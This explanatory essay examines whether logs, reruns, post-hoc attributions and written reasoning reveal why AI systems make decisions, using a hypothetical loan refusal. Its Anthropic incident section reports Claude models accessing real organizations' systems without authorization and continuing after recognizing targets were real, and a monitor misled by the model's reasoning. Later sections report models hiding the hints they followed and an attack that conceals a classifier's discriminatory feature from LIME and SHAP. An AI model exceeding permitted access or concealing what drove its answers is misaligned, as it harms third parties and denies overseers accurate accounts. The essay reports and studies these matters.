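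The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the software orders its additions differently for batches of different sizes. The server's load can therefore slightly change any one customer's token scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different word. Thinking Machines Lab found that ordinary text generation is not affected by the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed for the differences.

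The lab fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic so that numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. *CoRun* (2026) lists later approaches, including one that generates text with the faster arithmetic and uses the slower arithmetic only to check it.

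In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) instead fix the shape of the batch for the requests that need protection, so a lender could apply the method to credit decisions alone. One version ran more than twice as fast as a serving program with the rewritten arithmetic. They write that serving systems in November 2026 still did not provide reproducibility in practice. When they tested 188 requests that called for a tool, changing the batch changed the model's tool call in two of them. If every call carried that risk independently, an agent making twenty calls would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one call changing.

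BlockLock's guarantee holds only while the hardware, software versions and batch size stay the same. Methods like this also cannot recover an old decision from an ordinary shared server, because the lender has no record of the other customers' requests in the batch.

An investigator can get an explanation without repeating the run exactly, by running the original application 100 times and an altered one 100 times and comparing the number of refusals. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses the unaltered reruns as placebos. If the agent refused the original 90 times and the altered version 40 times, the change clearly matters. This comparison explains how likely a refusal was, but not why this particular run ended in one.

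Outside data also makes it harder to rerun the agent. By November the credit bureau may have corrected the woman's file, so a new query would return different data. The lender can give the agent the stored October replies instead, but an altered application may lead the agent to make a query that has no stored reply, and someone would then have to make one up. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* adds that some actions are irreversible. An agent that sends letters or moves money can only be rerun safely with simulated tools.

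The evidence may also be spread over several companies. The lender might hold the application and the letter, a software vendor the instructions and thresholds, and the model's provider the version history. Jankov and Piernot warn that the organization that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Some of that evidence is also kept only for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If the woman complained two months after the refusal, only the lender's records might be left. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents handle riskier work, such as financial decisions.

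### Integrity and meaning

To satisfy auditors, some companies offer tamper-proof storage, like the unalterable log in PYMNTS's housing report. In a common design, software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, and includes it in the next entry. If anyone later edits an entry, its hash no longer matches. A company could still recompute all the hashes to hide an edit, so it may give the latest one to an outsider. This protects the woman in a dispute, because the lender can't secretly add a second default to her file after she complains.

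The fingerprint depends only on the characters in the entry, not on what they mean. Even in tamper-proof storage, the four logged loan decisions would still fit both rules.

An intact log can also omit the event that caused a failure. Software between the model and a tool sometimes changes an instruction before the tool receives it, and a log of what the model wrote won't show the change. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports a test on 102 failures in which a language model, judging from each log as a whole, attributed 97 to the agent's model. A procedure that also checked the path from the model to the tool agreed much better with the reference labels.

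### Anthropic's incident assessment

In 2026 Anthropic revised its interpretation of an unchanged set of transcripts within about six weeks. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", on the grounds that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of a simulated exercise. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It now thought the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about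 Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The transcripts showed which models were involved, what each one did and wrote, and in what order, but investigators first had to find the right transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 and missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August. To find out why the models acted as they did, investigators edited the transcripts, restarted the models partway through and counted what they did next.

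Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and carried on anyway. As with the loan log, several rules would fit that behavior. When investigators added evidence that the company was real, the model acted against it in 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent without. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23 percent, and with an explicit prohibition in the user's turn it fell to zero. The model's behavior depended on signs of whether access was permitted, which it almost never mentioned in its reasoning.

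Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. If that belief had controlled its actions, evidence against it should have changed them. The model was rerun from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that it was on the real internet. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45 percent. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, so the belief may have had some influence, but much less than the transcript suggested.

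In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that an unreleased research model had stopped after recognizing a real company. When investigators restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, so the real name did make a difference. But nobody could have learned from reading the original transcript that it recorded a rare outcome. The reruns were too short to rule out that the model would have stopped later.

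Anthropic also questioned the models partway through the transcripts. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when investigators described the question as private. Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output hinted that Mythos 5 registered its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, but Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions. The edited reruns also have weaknesses. In the longer ones, another model had to invent the results of tool calls, and the tested model's earlier misconduct stayed in the transcript, where it may have encouraged more.

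A fuller record misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when investigators removed the reasoning from the record.

None of these methods can trace the behavior back to training, so Anthropic also searched its training data and compared versions of the model. It found no single root cause but concluded that leaving out some exercises in respecting limits had probably contributed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to do this kind of work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), METR asks for complete transcripts, the ability to run the models and reproduce the behavior, interviews with staff and searches of training data. Anthropic has agreed to give METR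 wide access for an initial eight weeks. A lender that rents its model could try edited reruns while the provider still offered that version, but it could not examine the model's internal activity or training data.

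## Do explanations produced after a decision describe how the model decided?

If the lender has kept its March scoring model, it can rerun the woman's application with any changes. The main post-hoc explanation methods automate such reruns. LIME and SHAP alter an application many times and condense the resulting scores into feature attributions, while counterfactual methods search for a change that would have turned the refusal into an approval. All these methods start from the model's actual outputs, and the doubts about them concern what is lost when software reduces thousands of outputs to a few numbers or one sentence.

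### How LIME fits a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that someone can run. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes the usual procedure for tables of data such as loan applications:

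1. The software makes up a large number of applications, drawing each value at random from a bell curve with the same average and spread as the original data.
2. It runs the model on all of them and records the scores.
3. It gives each made-up application a weight, which is larger the closer the application is to the real one.
4. It fits a linear formula to the scores, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Errors on heavily weighted applications count most.
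5. It presents the coefficients as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues look for the surrogate *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the model *f* in the neighborhood of the application, *π* defines that neighborhood, and *Ω* penalizes complexity. For text, LIME deletes words instead of drawing new values, and for images it greys out patches.

LIME works well for finding certain faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. They found that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Once developers know which word to suspect, they can delete it from other posts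 and see whether the classifications change.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal why, because the color is everywhere. If the model's score curves sharply near the case being explained, no linear formula will fit it well. The software can measure and report how well the formula fits. Researchers have since changed nearly every step of the method. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists versions that draw samples differently, define closeness differently or fit a decision tree instead of a linear formula.

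### How SHAP divides up a score

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the rule as adding players one at a time in random order and crediting each with the average change their arrival makes.

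Suppose a small lender's model looks at only two facts, high debt and a missed payment. It gives a refusal score of 0.1 to an applicant with neither, 0.3 to one with high debt alone, 0.2 to one with a missed payment alone, and 0.8 to one with both. An applicant with both wants to know how much each fact contributed. There are two orders in which to add them:

| Order | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
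|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Missed payment first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The attributions are 0.4 for debt and 0.3 for the missed payment. They add up to 0.7, the difference between this applicant's score of 0.8 and the 0.1 that someone with neither would get.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The numbers must add up to the model's actual score, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. This is a strong argument for SHAP if people need one number per feature.

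If a model has 17 inputs, they can be ordered in about 356 trillion ways. An input's contribution depends only on which inputs came before it, not on their order, so the software would need to run only 131,072 combinations. It usually runs a sample of those and estimates the rest.

It also needs a definition of leaving a feature out. Every applicant has an income, so it can't be treated as absent the way a missed payment can. Lundberg and Lee define the score for an incomplete application as the average score among people who share the features added so far. That average is hard to calculate, so software commonly fills the gaps with values from other applicants, as if the features were unrelated. But if the software replaces the woman's $15,000 request with someone else's $3,000 and keeps her income of $38,000 and her loan-to-income ratio of 39 percent, it scores an applicant who can't exist.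 According to *shapr* (2025), which presents software for avoiding this problem, such combinations can make the results misleading when features depend strongly on each other.

Keeping the features realistic can give a positive attribution to a feature the model never used. Suppose the model uses income but not postcode, and people in some postcodes earn less. Learning an applicant's postcode then changes the score one should expect, so postcode can get a positive attribution. Someone asking which facts about a person predict her score might prefer the realistic version, but an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know whether the model used the postcode.

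### How software finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions to people with counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have changed the outcome. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan on an income of £45,000, with all other inputs unchanged. Ideally, a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would lead to the other outcome.

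Software can search for an altered application *x′* that would change the decision. A standard method minimizes *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*). The first term is large when the altered application's score, *f*(*x′*), is far from the desired score *y′*, and the second is large when the altered application is far from the real one, *x*. Raising *λ* forces the search to reach the desired score. For a neural network, software can calculate which small adjustment to the application would move the score most, then repeat this until the decision flips. Researchers use the same technique to make images that classifiers mislabel. The score from a model built from decision trees changes in jumps, so the software has to test candidate applications instead.

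The distance *d* needs a common scale for things that don't have one, such as a dollar of income and a missed payment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify this as a key difficulty in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. If $10,000 of income counts as a small change, the lender's letter will advise the woman to earn more, and if it counts as a large one, the letter might tell her to borrow less. Both statements would be true. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may involve something they can't change.

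### Three models with the same attributions

In the two-fact example, suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The table compares the model described above with two others.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither fact | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High debt alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Missed payment alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
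| SHAP attribution to debt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP attribution to missed payment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Decision without the missed payment | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Decision without the debt | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant would get the same SHAP explanation for all three models. If she then had the missed payment removed from her record, the first model would approve her loan and the other two would refuse it again.

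The models differ in how the two facts combine. In the first, debt alone adds 0.2 and a missed payment alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7, and SHAP splits the extra 0.4 equally between them. In the second, their effects add up. In the third, their effects overlap, so together they add less than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the shortfall equally. As a result, nobody can tell from the two attributions which kind of model produced them.

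LIME can produce different explanations for the three models. Suppose it gives full weight to the actual application, half weight to each of the two applications with one fact removed, and quarter weight to the one with both removed. Its coefficients for debt and the missed payment are then 0.47 and 0.37 for the first model, 0.40 and 0.30 for the second, and 0.33 and 0.23 for the third. For an application with only the debt, the fitted formulas predict scores of 0.39, 0.50 and 0.61. Only the second is exact, but all three fall on the correct side of the cut-off. With equal weights, though, LIME would give all three models coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3, the same as SHAP's.

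Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and they derive the weights that would make it return Shapley values. They also note that LIME's numbers need not add up to the model's actual score. In the first model, LIME's formula gives the applicant 0.76 instead of 0.80. For an applicant who wants to know how removing one fact would change the score, that error matters less than the information SHAP loses by averaging.

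### Randomization, disagreement and deception

The best-known early test concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases. Some methods produced maps that changed, but others, including the popular guided backpropagation, produced maps that stayed much the same because they mostly traced the image's edges. Even a method that passes these tests can highlight the wrong parts of an image.

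Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether post-hoc explanations reveal a model's reliance on misleading patterns when users don't already know what to look for, and found that the methods they tried were largely ineffective. This limits what we can conclude from the newsgroup example, where anyone could see that "Posting" was an odd clue to someone's religion. A credit model's reliance on an innocent-looking feature would be much easier to miss.

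Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered. Many of the data scientists they asked said they used improvised rules to choose between conflicting explanations. Pratama and Tseng's two attribution methods also ranked the features in their credit model differently. Such differences don't always mean there is an error. In the two-fact example, LIME's 0.47 and SHAP's 0.4 are both correct because they measure different things about the first model, but a lender that computes both can publish whichever looks better.

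*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024), a philosophical paper on when simplified explanations deceive, cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020), who hid a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Both methods use artificial inputs that often look unlike real ones, and the attack exploited that difference. A dishonest lender could use a model that discriminates when an application looks genuine and follows a harmless rule when it looks artificial. The attributions would then mostly describe the harmless rule. An attack designed for SHAP also affected LIME, but one designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP.

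### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that some of these failures are unavoidable for a large family of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as 0.4 and 0.3 do in the example. It is linear if, when two models are added together, the attributions for the combined model are the sums of the attributions for each. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

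According to the theorem, when the range of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, inferring a model's behavior from such attributions can be no better than random guessing. The first two models in the table illustrate this. Suppose a reader who sees only the attributions 0.4 and 0.3 has to say whether removing the missed payment would reverse the refusal. A reader who always says yes is right about the first model and wrong about the second. A reader who says yes 70 percent of the time is right 70 percent of the time about the first and 30 percent of the time about the second. However the reader answers, the two rates add up to 100 percent, as they would for someone who never saw the attributions.

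The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads people about the models that lenders actually use. Someone who knew that a model's effects were purely additive, like the second model's, could safely interpret its attributions. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, because LIME's numbers need not add up to the output, but LIME still has the other problems.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to two practical tasks: advising people how to get a different decision and checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. This can outperform much more complex attribution methods. In the example, the lender would only have to score the applicant again without the missed payment.

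### Retraining and unstable rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a theorem about what happens to attributions when a lender retrains a model in which some features carry much the same information, such as annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Because training involves chance, one run may produce a model that relies on income and the next a model that relies on the ratio, and both can be about equally accurate. In the paper's example, a lender retrains on the same data 20 times, and SHAP ranks income first about half the time.

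Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same across retraining and put every pair of features in order. They checked the proof by computer and also found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting a tie between features that the average can't separate.

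An unstable ranking can still be faithful. If the model that refused the woman relied on her income, an attribution that ranks income first is correct for that model, even if a retrained model would have relied on something else. The average over 25 models describes what this kind of training tends to produce, so it would fit better in a lender's general account of its policy than in a letter about one refusal. But the woman might reasonably object that the reason in her letter depended on a random number.

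### The rationalization objection

Some critics reject surrogate explanations altogether. In a 2021 article, Boris Babic and colleagues called what people get from them "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they offer need not be the reasons behind the decision. Fleisher names this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as an argument:

1. The explaining model computes something different from the original model.
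2. It sometimes predicts a different output.
3. An explaining model that differs in both ways probably doesn't provide much understanding of the original.
4. So these explanations probably don't provide much understanding.

In the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models in such decisions. If a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate a complex one, always agreed with the complex model, a lender could use the surrogate and discard the complex model. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about some applicants, and those who receive the explanations don't know whether they are among them.

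The evidence supports her claim that surrogates can be inaccurate. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model in nearly 85 percent of cases, so it was wrong about at least one in seven. Better software may not solve this. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, which argues for such methods, acknowledges proofs from 2024 and 2025 that finding explanations both simple and exactly faithful is computationally intractable for most complex models.

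Rudin's advice fits the March model better than the October agent. The March model takes 17 numbers and categories from a form, and a readable model can often do about as well with data like that. The October agent reads payslips and letters, and nobody has a short decision tree that can do that. Fleisher notes that many developers see neural networks as much more accurate at tasks such as image recognition and translation. A lender could still follow Rudin in part by using a complex model to extract the facts from the documents and a readable one to decide on the loan.

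The objection doesn't apply to counterfactuals in the same way, since the software finds them by running the original model. As long as someone has checked that the model approves the altered application, the statement about it is true.

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and denies the third. He argues that science also relies on models that are false and predict imperfectly. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as tiny elastic balls that don't attract one another. Real molecules do attract one another, and at high pressure the law's predictions go wrong. Students who learn the law still come to understand something about gases.

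Fleisher identifies three ways in which deliberate falsehoods help people understand, and finds all three in LIME. First, they make a model simple enough to follow. LIME does this by replacing a neural network with a short formula. Second, they show what a person can ignore. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME does the same with features that barely affected the decision. Third, they direct attention to the pattern someone cares about. LIME examines applications close to the real one because an applicant can make a small change to her income more easily than a large one.

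He admits that very simple false models are easy to make, so these benefits are only some evidence that a falsehood is useful. An explaining model must also meet the standards applied to scientific models, such as making accurate predictions. He concedes that many current uses of these methods may not meet those standards, and he defends the methods only against the claim that they could never provide real understanding.

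### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan contrasts the gas law, which leaves out things that make almost no difference under the conditions where people use it, with a bad simplification in a Dutch public health institute's 2021 model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing time, the model cut off nitrogen from roads after five kilometers but tracked nitrogen from farms much further. The cutoff distorted what the model was supposed to measure, overstating farms' share of the pollution. The institute later removed the simplification.

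Sullivan turns this into a series of conditions. The explanation needs a purpose that suits the situation. The method of simplifying must fit that purpose, and its users must be able to justify it. The explanation must also pass a test of whether the simplification has distorted anything that matters. The people who receive the explanation should understand what it is for and where it stops being reliable.

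Sullivan considers several rules for the test. The strictest requires the explaining model to give the same output as the original for every input. Another requires the original model's decision to stay the same when the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. Weaker versions of these rules require them to hold only with a certain probability. LIME and SHAP fail the strictest rule, and Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the removal rule directly. She concludes that both methods are likely to distort things that make a difference.

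The two-fact example shows why the choice of test matters. SHAP's explanation can be treated as a model that starts at 0.1, adds 0.4 for high debt and adds 0.3 for a missed payment. This matches the second model exactly. For the first model, it is right about three of the four possible applicants but wrongly refuses the one with high debt alone. For the third, it is again right about three of the four but wrongly approves the one with a missed payment alone. Yet the explanation passes the removal test for all three models. There is nothing to remove, because SHAP treats neither fact as irrelevant. An explanation can therefore pass a sensible test and still mislead an applicant about what to do next.

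Whether Fleisher's reply succeeds depends on what the reader wants to know. If the applicant asks whether her debt counted against her, or whether it counted for more than the missed payment, the attributions lead her to the right answer in all three models. But if she asks whether clearing the missed payment would get her the loan, the answer depends on how the two facts combine, which SHAP doesn't show, and the simplification is more like the Dutch one. Users of the gas law know roughly at what pressures it fails, but the applicant can't tell where the attributions fail unless the lender runs the model again, and then it could simply tell her the result.

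A developer is in a better position, because they can use rough attributions to choose a feature to investigate and then test whether the model relies on it, as with the word "Posting". Fleisher's comparison with science fits this use well, since scientists also use simplified models to decide which experiments to run.

Sullivan suggests that several imperfect explanations together might succeed where one fails, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. In the example, combining SHAP's attributions with the result of removing each fact would distinguish the three models. With 17 features there would be far more to report, and people may find conflicting explanations confusing, so she thinks this approach may suit auditors better than applicants.

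Counterfactuals can also mislead, even when they are all true. Suppose the applicant's sex was the biggest influence on the model's decision, but a smaller loan would also have led to approval. A lender that wants to give useful advice will tell her to borrow less, since she can act on that. If she takes this advice as the reason for the refusal, the advice conceals the discrimination. Sullivan therefore wants lenders to make clear whether they are explaining a decision or recommending what to do.

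### From the model to the borrower

Advice to an applicant also depends on facts outside the model. A counterfactual may show that the model would approve her with less debt and everything else unchanged. But if she uses her savings to pay off the debt, and the model counts savings, a second input has changed. Sullivan cites a 2020 survey by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who found that most methods for giving such advice don't try to represent how changing one feature would affect the others.

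A similar problem arises when researchers use explanations to learn about the world. In medicine, physics and economics, they train models to predict an outcome and then use SHAP or LIME to find out what drives it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test examines whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

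Missed payments might predict default because unstable work causes both. A model could then predict very well by relying heavily on missed payments, and a faithful attribution would correctly give them a large score. That score wouldn't show that clearing a missed payment makes someone a safer borrower. A more detailed explanation wouldn't show it either, because it would still describe only the model. Oh and Jin extend this argument to explanations that trace the circuits inside a neural network.

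They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses if researchers have independent theory or evidence to judge those hypotheses by. The argument is not an objection to using post-hoc methods to describe models, and such a description is all the woman needs to find out why the lender refused her. To argue that the model is wrong about people like her, she needs evidence about how those people repaid their loans.

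## Does a language model's written reasoning show what determined its answer?

The October agent wrote its page of reasoning before it refused the woman's loan, so the reasoning could have influenced the decision, unlike a LIME or SHAP attribution, which is computed afterwards. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the agent relied on that reasoning, or what else it relied on, even though the timing makes a reasoning trace look like a better guide to the decision than an attribution.

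### How the text feeds back into the model

A language model scores the possible next tokens by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text, and the last layer's activations are converted into the scores. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The stack of layers has a fixed depth, so the model can do only a limited number of sequential calculation steps before it produces a token. It can get around this limit by writing. If the agent has to add up six payslips with overtime, it can write down a subtotal, which then becomes part of its input for the next token. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions Levy and colleagues' suggestion that a trace is best regarded as external storage for a computation, not as a message to a reader.

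However, the trace leaves out most of the model's computation. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, has 42 layers that each produce 3,584 numbers per token (a word or word fragment), or about 150,000 numbers in total. Later tokens can draw directly on the activations of earlier ones, so a line in the credit file can affect the refusal without appearing in the trace. The network also does many things at once. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. It combines something like a lookup table, for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60, with other features that calculate the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

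### Needed, settled beforehand or incomplete

The agent's page of reasoning could relate to the refusal in several ways. If the agent calculated the woman's monthly income by adding up her payslips on that page, the refusal depends on what it wrote there, and a different subtotal might have led to approval.

Perhaps the old default determined the agent's decision as soon as it read the credit file. The agent could still have written a page weighing her income against her rent. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning because the model reasons towards an answer that is already fixed, even though the reasoning is written before the answer.

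A trace can also be accurate but incomplete. It might correctly report that the size of the loan counted against the applicant, but leave out the branch employee's note recommending refusal, which also counted. The agent could still have needed the trace to reach its answer, if it relied on both the subtotal written there and the note.

Written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer may still not describe how the model works. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish whether the text constrains the answer from whether it reflects the computation inside the network. Whether readers interpret the reasoning correctly is a third question.

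### Hint tests

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then tended to choose that position for new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks, and the written explanations never mentioned the pattern.

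Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended it to 12 models that anyone can download. His procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor.
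3. If it switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. When they trained models in settings that rewarded following hints, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

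Young used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases that his judge could assess in which a hint influenced a model's answer. Acknowledgment rates averaged 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not generally acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged 79 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 36 percent of those based on the claim that the model had given the same answer before.

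A model can mention a hint in its trace but leave it out of its final answer. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93 percent and zero. If the lender's agent behaved like this, the branch note might come up in its trace but not in the letter to the applicant.

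Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so his results may overstate how often an influence on the answer appears in the trace. He cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A model that questions a bad hint has a reason to write about it. If the branch note is sound advice, the agent might follow it without mentioning it.

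### The judge's part in the score

A companion paper, Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three methods of judging the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search rated 74.4 percent of them faithful. A combined method, which passed the traces without a keyword to a panel of three language models, rated 82.6 percent faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, as the sole judge of every trace, rated 69.7 percent faithful. The table compares the last two methods by type of hint.

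| What the hint claimed | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favors this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for the hint that gives a professor's opinion, because traces often mention the opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. Claude's judgments also changed the models' ranking, moving Qwen3.5-27B from first under the combined method to seventh.

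The right standard depends on what the reader needs from the trace. An auditor who finds the branch note mentioned in the agent's trace knows what to investigate, even if the trace understates its importance. The applicant needs the stricter standard because she wants to know why the lender refused her. Rates measured by different standards can't be compared, and the difference in standards partly explains why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

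The figures of 25 and 39 percent describe models from early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Developers have not supplied a straightforward replacement. Newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Anthropic was therefore partly mistaken when it wrote in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that its hint tests no longer gave meaningful results because recent Claude models rarely followed the hints. A larger obstacle is that the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models give outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so an outsider's hint test now measures the summary. OpenAI has tested whether monitoring software can catch GPT-6 Astra misbehaving by reading its trace, but a trace can reveal misbehavior without including everything that influenced an answer.

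### Cutting and altering the trace

Researchers can change a model's reasoning trace and see whether its answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them or replaced them with dots. The effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task, and larger models' answers tended to depend less on the written reasoning.

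Jia and Mu altered one step of a correct trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They might change a 2 to a 7 in a sum, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The model then either gave a wrong answer or recovered. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Questions | Correct answers without interference | Altered traces that led to a wrong answer |
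|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on the trace. The comparison was flawed because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics questions but sentences in the others. When they also altered sentences in the mathematics questions, 6.5 percent of the errors reached the answer, compared with 64.5 percent when they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

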